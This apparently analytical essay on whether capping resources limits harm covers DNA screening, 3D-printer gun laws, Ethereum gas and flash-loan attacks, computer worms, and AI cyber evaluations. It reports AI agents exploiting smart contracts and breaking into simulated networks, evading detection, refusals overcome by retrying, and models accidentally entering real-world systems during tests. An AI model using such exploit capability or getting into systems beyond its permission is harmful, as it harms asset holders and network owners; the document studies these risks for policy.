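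The results are very different for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four sets they beat experts who had no AI. The contrast suggests that AI helps a lot when people lack only information, and much less when they also need hands-on skill.

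The laboratory trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also well over a year old, and later ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

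The trial was also easier than a real attack because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Still, nine of the 153 (about 6%) completed the core tasks. Lack of training is a serious obstacle for one beginner, but at the same rate, a thousand beginners would produce nearly 60 successes. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skill.

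### Benchtop synthesisers and laboratories for hire

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees each order or has staff who can ask what the DNA is for. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. According to NTI, the new policy also requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline.

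That moves the check into equipment that the user controls, and a user who wants to get around it can work on the machine in private. The rule also applies only to new machines, and Wang reports Gronvall's concern that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Manufacturers could exert some further control by refusing to supply unscreened machines with the fresh chemicals that synthesisers need.

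Contract laboratories, which carry out experiments for paying customers, change the other complement, skill. A customer who lacks skill can hire people who have it, so the low success rate of novices working alone is less of a barrier, especially if the laboratory's staff don't know what the work is for. But hiring a laboratory also brings back an outside party who can turn the customer away, which helps only if the laboratory asks about the work. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers DNA screening and laboratory regulation in the same chapter. That is sensible, because strict checks on DNA would do less good if a laboratory would buy the DNA and run the experiment for anyone who paid.

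### Guns from household printers

A person needs much less to use a file for a printed gun. A basic 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars and fits on a desk. Hobbyists, schools and small businesses use printers to make toys, brackets and spare parts. The machine does most of the shaping that once took a skilled metalworker. The designer's skill is in the file, so anyone with a copy benefits from it.

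Ammunition is another complement, because a gun is useless without it and a household printer can't make it. In a country that controls ammunition tightly, it may be a better input to restrict than the printer, but in the United States, millions of ordinary gun owners already have some.

Criminals' use of printed guns is hard to measure because the guns have no serial numbers and police statistics often group them with other home-made weapons, including those built from kits. In one prominent case, police reported finding a printed pistol when they arrested a suspect in the 2024 killing of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson. But Americans own hundreds of millions of factory-made guns, so printed ones are probably a small share of the guns used in crime in the United States. They matter more to people whom the law bars from buying a gun, and in countries where legal guns are scarce.

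### The 2026 printer laws

In 2026 several American states considered requiring 3D printers to block the printing of guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press story from June, describes a "first-of-its-kind law" and legislation in two of the most populous states. California's bill, AB 2047, drew much of the attention. The version described that month in *California moves to ban the sale of 3D printers* (Amir, 2026) would have banned the sale of printers without a "firearm blueprint detection algorithm".

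Stevenson (2026) reports in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* that the final version passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18. Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced in late September that he had signed it. The gun-control group Everytown called California the second state to require such safeguards, according to the Drudge Retort's *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (2026).

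Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued that the law "stops these weapons at the source", adding that a printed gun has no serial number or paper trail (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for acting before the gun exists, since police can't trace it to a seller afterwards.

The law does not block any printing yet, though. Manufacturers do not have to include the blocking technology until ASTM, an international standards organisation, publishes a standard for it (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*), and ASTM has not written one. Printers that people already own are exempt.

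Critics doubt that anyone can write a workable standard. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as ordinary parts. His example is a model hand drill that looks somewhat like a gun. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, also raises the risk of mistaking machine parts for gun parts.

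Even accurate software would wrongly block many print jobs, because so few jobs are gun parts. Suppose that one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches every gun part but also blocks 1% of everything else. It would then block about 1,000 other jobs for each gun part. These figures are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same problem. Making the software more lenient would spare honest users, but it would also make gun files easier to disguise.

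Mir and Braun (2026) wrote *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, while the bill was still before the legislature. They called the mandate impossible to implement and a danger to privacy, free speech and consumer rights. The privacy concern arises because software that looks for guns has to inspect everything people print. Waiting for a standard delays these problems but does not solve them.

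### Few suppliers and many owners

Turning a file into an object requires a machine in both cases, but controlling DNA synthesis is much more promising than controlling 3D printing. Most synthetic DNA has come from a limited number of companies, though far more than make advanced chips. These companies have staff who can investigate a suspicious order, and most of their customers are laboratories with a name and an address. If screening software wrongly flags an order, the scientist can explain it to the staff, but someone whose home printer wrongly refuses a job has nobody to persuade.

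Exempting existing machines also weakens controls on printers more than controls on synthesisers. If owners retired a tenth of the old printers each year, 59% would still be in use after five years, and people can sell a working printer rather than discard it. Many printers also run software that their owners can replace, and the plastic they use is cheap and has many other uses. A government could try to find every unscreened synthesiser through its manufacturer's sales records, but it would have little hope of finding every printer.

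A buyer whose DNA order slipped past screening would still need the skill to make a weapon from it in the laboratory, whereas a printer owner who gets past the software has a machine that does most of the manufacturing. But a successful biological attack could kill far more people than an attack with a gun, so a small chance that someone gets past both the screening and the laboratory work matters more.

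DNA synthesis could also become more like 3D printing. Cheaper benchtop machines would spread to more places, and better AI coaching or laboratory automation would reduce the skill needed after synthesis. If synthesisers became as common as printers, regulators would depend on checks inside machines whose owners might want to defeat them. The American policy already requires such checks in new synthesisers, while most synthesisers still belong to laboratories.

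## Blockchain programs: fees for computation and loans without capital

The owner of a printer or a DNA synthesiser can tamper with a check built into the machine, but no single owner can disable the meter in Ethereum, a public network for holding and moving digital money. Every computer on the network, or node, runs every program itself, and all the nodes have to agree on the results. If one node's meter were altered, its results would no longer match the others'.

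Programs on Ethereum, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out as their code directs, without anyone approving the payment. People use them to trade, lend and borrow. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that smart contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion in assets.

### A fee for every step

A program that never finished would tie up every node at once, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether a program will finish. Ethereum therefore charges for each step in units called gas. According to *Gas and fees*, a guide on Ethereum's website, putting a number into short-term memory costs 3 gas, while writing one to a new place in permanent storage costs 22,100. Every transaction also costs at least 21,000 gas before any code runs.

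The sender sets a limit on the gas that a transaction may use, so even a program written to loop forever has to stop. If the program finishes early, the sender gets the unused gas back. If the gas runs out first, the nodes undo everything the program did, and the sender still pays for the work.

Senders pay for gas in ether, the network's currency. At 12 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, a simple payment, which uses 21,000 units, costs 0.000252 ether.

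The network as a whole also has a limit. Nodes add a block of transactions to the shared record every 12 seconds, and each block can use at most 60 million gas, enough for about 2,850 simple payments. After a completely full block, the minimum price of gas rises by 12.5%. Filling 100 blocks in a row, which takes 20 minutes, would multiply that price by more than 100,000, so anyone trying to clog the network this way would soon run out of money.

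Gas is close to an ideal cap on computing. Nothing can run on Ethereum without it, and it covers every node's work, so a program can't use machines whose work isn't counted. But gas measures work only approximately, because the amount charged for each operation is someone's estimate.

### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016 an attacker found operations on Ethereum whose fees were far too low. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes the first wave. The attacker repeatedly called an instruction that looks up the size of another program's code. Nodes had to read from disk about 50,000 times, and some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check. The network never stopped, but it produced blocks at only a third to a half of the usual rate.

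Each lookup cost 20 gas. As an emergency measure, Buterin asked users to vote the block limit down to 1.5 million gas, about a third of its level at the time. This cut the longest possible processing time by about two-thirds, but also reduced honest users' capacity by the same proportion.

The lasting repair was to change the gas prices. On 18 October the developers released a hard fork, a change of rules that every node has to install, which raised the price of a lookup from 20 gas to 700. The cost of 50,000 lookups rose from a million gas to 35 million, about eight times what a block could then hold.

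Another instruction was free. It deletes a program and sends any money left in it to an account, creating the account if it does not exist. *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attacker created about 19 million accounts this way, and every node had to store them all. The developers then set a price of 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if the instruction creates an account. At that price, creating the same accounts would have used 570 billion gas, enough to fill more than 120,000 blocks at the gas limit in place before the attacks.

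CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming* reports new attacks after the first repricing, and another request to lower the gas limit. A second fork followed in November. According to Jameson (2016), in *Hard Fork No. 4*, it let nodes clear out the empty accounts, raised another price, and limited the size of programs because an attacker could read a very large program repeatedly for a fixed fee.

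The attacker had raised the yield, in the sense used for coal and computer chips, by getting much more work from each unit of gas than the designers had intended. The gas limit held throughout, so the total work was still capped, and the developers could lower that cap once they knew which price was wrong.

Repricing could still miss some wrong prices. Chen and colleagues timed the operations after the repricing and found that one kind of division took more than four times as long as another with the same fee. They argue that fixed prices may always leave something underpriced, since hardware, software and the amount of stored data keep changing. They propose instead to raise an operation's price automatically when programs start using it much more than before. In tests on a private network, this stopped both known and new attacks.

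Ethereum's developers still revise the prices by hand. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that the developers last adjusted the prices for stored data in 2021 and that the data has grown a lot since. They want to correct the prices before they raise the block limit to 200 million gas. But some smart contracts have the old prices written into them and could fail under the new ones. In October 2026 the developers postponed a test of the Glamsterdam upgrade after a security firm found that the upgrade would leave a few projects open to attack. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has since announced that the upgrade will go ahead unchanged, with the test on 15 December.

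A single meter also has to cover computing, sending data and storing it permanently, which are different resources. *More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu and Leonardos, 2026) shows that a single price tends to follow whichever resource is most in demand, leaving the others underused. In its toy example, storage reaches its target while computing reaches only half of its target. In simulations based on real demand, separate prices let the network do 4% to 34% more computing with similarly low congestion.

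### Loans that last for one transaction

Gas measures the work of processing a transaction, not the amount of money it moves. Sending one ether uses 21,000 gas, and so does sending 10,000 ether, because the nodes do the same work in both cases. A limit on gas therefore doesn't limit how much money a thief can take.

Manipulating a market or buying votes takes capital, but a thief on Ethereum can borrow it with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Either every step of a transaction takes effect or none does. The lender's program pays out the money, the borrower's program uses it, and the lender's program then checks that the money has come back with any fee. If it hasn't, the nodes undo the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender can therefore lend to a stranger without collateral.

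*Flashot* (2021), an early study of these loans, notes that a borrower can take as much as the lender's pool contains, and that a failed attempt costs little more than the transaction fee. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes a February 2020 case in which a trader borrowed 10,000 ether, then worth about $2.6 million, and paid less than a hundredth of a cent in interest. The trader made about 1,194 ether, or more than $300,000, by distorting the price on one exchange and then closing out the position in 74 further transactions.

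Money is a rival input, meaning that two people cannot use the same money at once. But a flash loan ties up the lender's money for only one transaction, and then the next borrower can have it. Although money is scarce in principle, this makes it almost free to use, at least for a scheme that fits into one transaction.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a project on Ethereum that issued a coin, the Bean, meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited assets could vote on changes to the project's code, and bigger deposits carried more votes. In an emergency, a proposal could take effect at once if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the flaw was that new deposits carried votes immediately, no matter how briefly the depositor had held the assets.

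The attacker submitted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's assets, then waited a day. On 17 April, in one transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it, passed the proposal with more than 78% of the votes, took the assets and repaid the loans.

| Item | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker's own deposit, needed to make a proposal | $0.2 million |
| Borrowed in three coins tied to the dollar | $1,000 million |
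| Fees on those three loans | $0.9 million |
| Total loss | $182 million |
| Kept by the attacker | $76 million |

Most of these figures come from *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, an analysis by the security company CertiK. The fee is the difference between the amounts it lists as borrowed and repaid. The deposit figure is less certain. *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), a student presentation by Team Loan Rangers, puts it at 212,858 Beans, bought for 73 ether.

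The attacker kept much less than the victims lost. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, counted about $77 million stolen in assets other than Beans (*Beanstalk Governance Exploit*, 2022). The attacker also took some 36 million Beans, but the coin fell to around 22 cents and the team destroyed the stolen Beans. Beanstalk had no venture investors to refund its users, as Merkle Science's *Hack Track* (2022) points out.

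Gas cost very little compared with these sums. A block could hold 30 million gas in 2022. Even if the attack had filled a whole block at an illustrative price of 100 gwei per unit, the gas would have cost 3 ether, or about $9,000. A cap on the attacker's own money would have prevented the attack only if it were below roughly $200,000, and any higher cap would have left the loss at $182 million. The effective limits were the size of the lenders' pools and the amount that Beanstalk held.

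Many organisations that run on blockchains have a fairly simple defence against flash loans of this kind, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such organisations by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024). They leave a delay between a proposal and the vote on it, then record how many voting tokens each person holds before voting starts. A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that issues it, so it can't supply tokens for a vote that starts later. Beanstalk's 24-hour wait didn't protect it because the wait applied to the proposal and not to the votes.

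With the right delay, an attacker has to buy the tokens or put up security for an ordinary loan, so capital is scarce again. This makes attacks harder but still possible. In November 2023 somebody spent ten hours buying voting tokens in Indexed Finance, a project most of its users had left, and proposed to take its remaining assets. Other holders narrowly voted this down. Six days later another attacker bought more tokens, and dropped the attempt only in return for about $10,000.

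Feichtinger and colleagues also compared the treasuries of 26 such organisations with the value of the tokens registered to vote. The treasury was often worth more, but much of it usually consisted of the organisation's own tokens, which would lose value in an attack. Without those, it was rarely worth more. The need for real capital therefore probably protects most of these organisations, though not all, by making an attack unprofitable.

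### AI agents that look for flaws

Beanstalk's attacker needed skill to find the flaw. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, measured how well AI agents can find and exploit such flaws. They chose smart contracts because a flaw's value can easily be measured by how much a thief can take, whereas the damage from AI intrusions into company networks is much harder to price.

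The benchmark SCONE-bench consists of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets up to 60 minutes with a simulated copy of the blockchain, and succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the network's currency. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million.

Some models may have read about the older attacks in their training data. When tested on contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the best three models together successfully attacked 19, about 56% of those tested, and took up to $4.6 million.

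All these contracts had known flaws, so the benchmark can't show whether looking for flaws is profitable. To test this, the team ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 available to trade. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all.

| Scan with OpenAI's GPT-5 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of one run on one contract | $1.22 |
| Cost of all 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
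| Simulated revenue from two flaws | $3,694 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The total profit was only about $218, and it came from two successes, so a slightly different selection of contracts could easily have produced a loss. Xiao and colleagues expect attacks to become more profitable, because attackers could skip unpromising contracts and use cheaper models. Over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed per successful exploit fell by about 70%, so the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many successes.

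### Why losses follow the victim's assets

Xiao and colleagues' finding about the size of losses is more important for capping. They compared the losses from 48 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of 2025 with several measures of code complexity, and found correlations close to zero. They conclude that an attacker's revenue depends mainly on how much the contract holds when the attack happens.

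This is partly arithmetic, since a thief can't take more money than is there. For example, one of the new flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it in October, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade. There is no reason to think that finding it in June would have cost more.

Skill also affects how much of the available money a thief gets. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking every pool of money that the same flaw exposed. Better information increased the amount taken, but other people's assets limited the total.

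A cap on an attacker's spending mainly limits the number of attempts, rather than the amount a successful one can take. At $1.22 a run, $100 pays for about 82 runs. If each run tested a different contract chosen at random from the 2,849, the chance of finding at least one of the two flaws would be about 6%. A tight budget therefore reduces the expected loss. But the amounts at stake vary widely, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the money in the benchmark's newer cases. In November 2025 a real attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application. A cap that allows even a few dozen attempts leaves some chance of a loss like that.

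SCONE-bench doesn't test the effect of a cap on capital. Each agent started with a million units of the network's currency, and a million ether was worth about $3 billion on the day of the Beanstalk attack. Some exploits may need little capital, and flash loans could fund others, but an exploit that takes several transactions might fail unless the agent has its own capital. We therefore can't infer from the results how much protection the spending limits on commercial AI agents would give.

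The low cost of a scan should help defenders too. An owner can check a contract for about $1.22, whereas the attacker in this experiment would spend $1,738 per flawed contract found. But getting somebody to act on the result is difficult. The developers of one flawed contract didn't answer, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. The team found no way to contact the developer of the other, and a real attacker drained about $1,000 from it four days after the agent discovered the flaw.

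### The 2026 results

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for Anthropic with 12 exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, when the training data of every model tested had already ended. Each model had eight tries at each contract. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Revenue had doubled roughly every three weeks among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months among earlier models.

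The rate depends on a few models and a dozen contracts, so it deserves less weight than the success on all 12. It also can't continue on these contracts, because a model that already exploits every one can raise its revenue only by taking more from each. The money in the contracts, rather than the ability to find flaws, will limit later models' revenue on this test.

Somebody had already exploited these contracts, so the $35 million does not estimate what the model would earn by scanning contracts that nobody has exploited. But the results make the small profit of 2025 less reassuring.

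### Limits on what a contract can pay out

If losses depend on how much the victim holds, limiting how much a contract can pay out should help more than limiting the attacker's computing. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that organisations could forbid any single proposal from spending the whole treasury, or let a group of trusted people veto it. Suppose Beanstalk had let no more than 5% of its assets leave in a day. A thief after the $77 million could have taken less than $4 million on the first day, before anyone had time to react. Honest users would also have had to wait for their money, which would hurt them in a panic.

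Such a limit works only if the attacker can't change it. Beanstalk's attacker won the power to change the code, and could have removed a payout limit. After the theft, the project gave control to a wallet that needs several people's signatures. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has long thought smart contracts a bad idea, wrote more generally in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, a comment on SCONE-bench, that "a human process is actually a security feature".

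People are slow, however, and *Blockchain Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the Beanstalk transaction was publicly visible for about 30 seconds before it took effect. The paper's detection software ranked it as the most abnormal transaction in the contract's history, so an automatic system might have paused the contract in time. But the software made that ranking after the attack, and a live system would also have to avoid freezing people's money over unusual but harmless transactions. Some attackers give no warning. A month before the Beanstalk attack, one took about $2 million from another project, Revest, in transactions that nobody could see until they were final.

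## Computer worms and AI intrusions: using other people's machines

A flash loan lets a thief use other people's money for the length of one transaction. Software can also use other people's computers, often for much longer and without the owners' knowledge. A limit on how much computing power someone may own or rent does not cover those machines.

The clearest example is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without anyone's help. Its author needs only one computer to release it. After that, the infected machines supply the computing power to run the worm and spread it further.

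### SQL Slammer

The SQL Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software, or a desktop version of it, through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured the outbreak by recording the traffic that reached several blocks of internet addresses. Their best data on the first few minutes came from an otherwise unused network.

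The program was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as a short paragraph. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, the copies were together sending more than 55 million messages a second to find new machines to infect. Within ten minutes, they had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. The team counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true total was higher, because its monitors could not detect every copy.

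Slammer did its damage by filling networks with traffic, which used up a rival input, network capacity, that other people had paid for. It did not steal or delete anything, but the traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) adds that data-entry terminals failed at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

### From one machine to 75,000

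A population that starts with one machine has 2ⁿ machines after n doublings. The number of doublings needed to reach 75,000 is therefore

log₂ 75,000 ≈ 16.2.

Doubling 16.2 times at 8.5 seconds per doubling takes 138 seconds. The table shows how much sooner the worm would have reached the same total if its author had started with more machines.

| Machines at the start | Doublings to 75,000 | Time at 8.5 seconds each |
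| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.2 | 138 seconds |
| 10 | 12.9 | 109 seconds |
| 100 | 9.6 | 81 seconds |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 53 seconds |

A rule limiting the worm's author to one machine instead of 1,000 would have delayed the outbreak by 85 seconds. A meter on the author's own equipment would have counted only one of the 75,000 machines involved.

These times are too short, because a worm slows down as it runs out of targets. Moore and colleagues describe its spread with a standard model of an epidemic in a limited population:

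new infections per second = k × I × (1 − I/N).

I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and k is how many machines each copy infects per second at the start. When I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As I approaches N, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The final total is N however many machines the worm's author began with, so the limit on Slammer's spread depended entirely on other people's computers.

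### What limited the worm

Slammer's speed depended on network capacity, because each copy sent messages as fast as its machine's internet connection allowed. A message took 404 bytes, including the addressing information, so a connection carrying 100 million bits a second could send about 31,000 messages a second. The highest rate observed from one machine was 26,000, and the average was about 4,000. After three minutes the copies were competing for the same connections, and growth slowed. But most of the vulnerable machines were still infected within minutes, so the shortage of capacity delayed the worm and protected few of them.

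The number of vulnerable machines mattered more, because it affected both how many machines the worm could infect and how fast it spread. The copies tried internet addresses at random. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses of the kind then in use, so roughly one in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 tries a second, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, so the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. That is close to the measured rate, given that the count of 75,000 vulnerable machines is a minimum. If half of them had been patched, each copy would have taken twice as long to find a new one, and the worm would have run out of targets after infecting half as many machines.

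An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy in *Code-Red*. That was nearly five times as many as Slammer infected, even though Code Red's population took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long as Slammer's. Code Red probably infected more machines because more were vulnerable to it.

Every owner could have copied Microsoft's patch, but installing it took an administrator's time, and time spent on one machine could not be spent on another. Six months after the patch's release, at least 75,000 machines still lacked it. The defenders' limited time therefore determined the size of this outbreak.

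### The Zero Energy test

Writing a worm or breaking into a company once required scarce human skill. AI models now supply some of that skill for the price of their computing time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability by having models try to break into simulated company networks on their own.

AISI's hardest test network so far, Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had no deliberately planted route, and that two OpenAI models still got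 in every time they completed a run. Their goal was to take control of the systems in the research part of the network, and they had to work out for themselves how to do it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Some news coverage compared this time with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that the time taken to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to pass it.

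In important ways, the test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated security software protected the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems from the start. They had no login details, but they were much like an intruder who is already inside the network.

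Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further differences given in AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Its size could help or hinder an attacker, since a smaller network is simpler to search but has fewer ways in. AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

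Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older of the two successful models, is more cautious. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. The findings are compatible, because a network with an accidental way in and nobody defending it isn't fully hardened. AISI nevertheless says its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for this category by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

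A cap on the attacker's own spending would have to be very low to prevent such an intrusion. The median cost was $168, so a limit of that amount per run would still have let about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finish. A $50 limit would have stopped nearly all of them. But a success cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, so a limit that works for one model may be too high for the next. An attacker could also split the spending across several accounts, unless someone tracked the total.

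The $168 covered the cost of running the model, but not the company's servers, which an intruder with administrative control could use at the company's expense. The test ended once the model had that control, so it provides no evidence about what a model would do with the machines afterwards.

### What an AI intruder could do with borrowed machines

Slammer could run on any vulnerable server because it was tiny. The largest openly released AI models need a dozen or so advanced chips, far more than an ordinary office has. So an intruder who wanted to run extra copies of such a model on stolen computing power would have to look mainly in data centres. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, but they are generally less capable.

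An attacker can also leave the model on the AI company's computers, instead of running it on the stolen machines, and have it direct ordinary programs that run elsewhere. The company's meter then counts all of the model's computation but none of the work done by the other machines.

How much a cap on the model's computing would limit the harm depends on how much of the attack needs the model. Overwhelming a network with traffic takes many machines but very little reasoning, as Slammer showed, so a cap on AI use would do almost nothing to stop it once the programs were running. Breaking into one well-defended network after another takes new reasoning each time, so a cap would reduce the number of attempts, much as it would for theft from smart contracts.

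Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means. A developer's budget for an evaluation would have counted the computing the models used, but not the outside systems they reached.

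### Models that anyone can download

A company can cap an account only if the customer uses the model on the company's computers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it privately without an account. Account limits can therefore restrain the strongest attackers only as long as the most capable closed models stay ahead of the open ones.

AISI concludes that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.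 On the long attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. The most informative comparison uses The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse than a less capable Claude model seven months older. Someone who can use only open models may therefore be further behind on whole attacks than on the separate skills.

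The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $100 spending limit set to allow one such run with a Claude model would have allowed two with GLM-5.2 and 84 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's runs achieved less, so these figures overstate its advantage. But on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus cost $12.50.

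The safeguards on the open models barely hindered AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame these refusals by retrying a few times.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, a comparable open model would appear between March and June 2027. That is a rough guess. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large gains that closed models made from April 2026. AISI also ran its tests before the release of Kimi K3's weights, so a stronger open model may already exist.

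In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. Resellers create another gap in the count, because the AI company may see only the reseller's account and not the people using it. The NCSC also noted that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, which suggests that many victims could have protected themselves with existing measures.

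### Detecting and expelling intruders

Sastry and colleagues argue that owners who detect intruders stealing their computing power can easily expel them. Expelled intruders lose access to the machines but can still use any information they have copied.

The answer also holds only if detection comes in time. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, and the traffic was unusually easy to block because it looked unlike anything else. Blocking it relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, since the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first blocks. They add that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, identifying the attack could have taken hours or days, and the owners of many infected machines might never have found out.

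A 15-hour intrusion gives defenders more of a chance to notice it, if somebody is watching. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, independently of the other hours. An intruder who needs t hours then escapes notice with probability 0.9ᵗ.

| Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
| --- | --- |
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 1% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 20% |
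| 5.3 hours (the fastest run) | 57% |

The 10% figure is invented, and a model that had to avoid attention might work more slowly. But the table shows how a security team that would almost always have caught the older model could miss the newer, faster one fairly often, even though the team had become no worse.

Some evidence suggests that models are improving less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra solved all the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the earlier model. This supports Sastry and colleagues, but a success rate of about half is still worrying, and Zero Energy couldn't test this because it had no defenders.

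### The virus throttle

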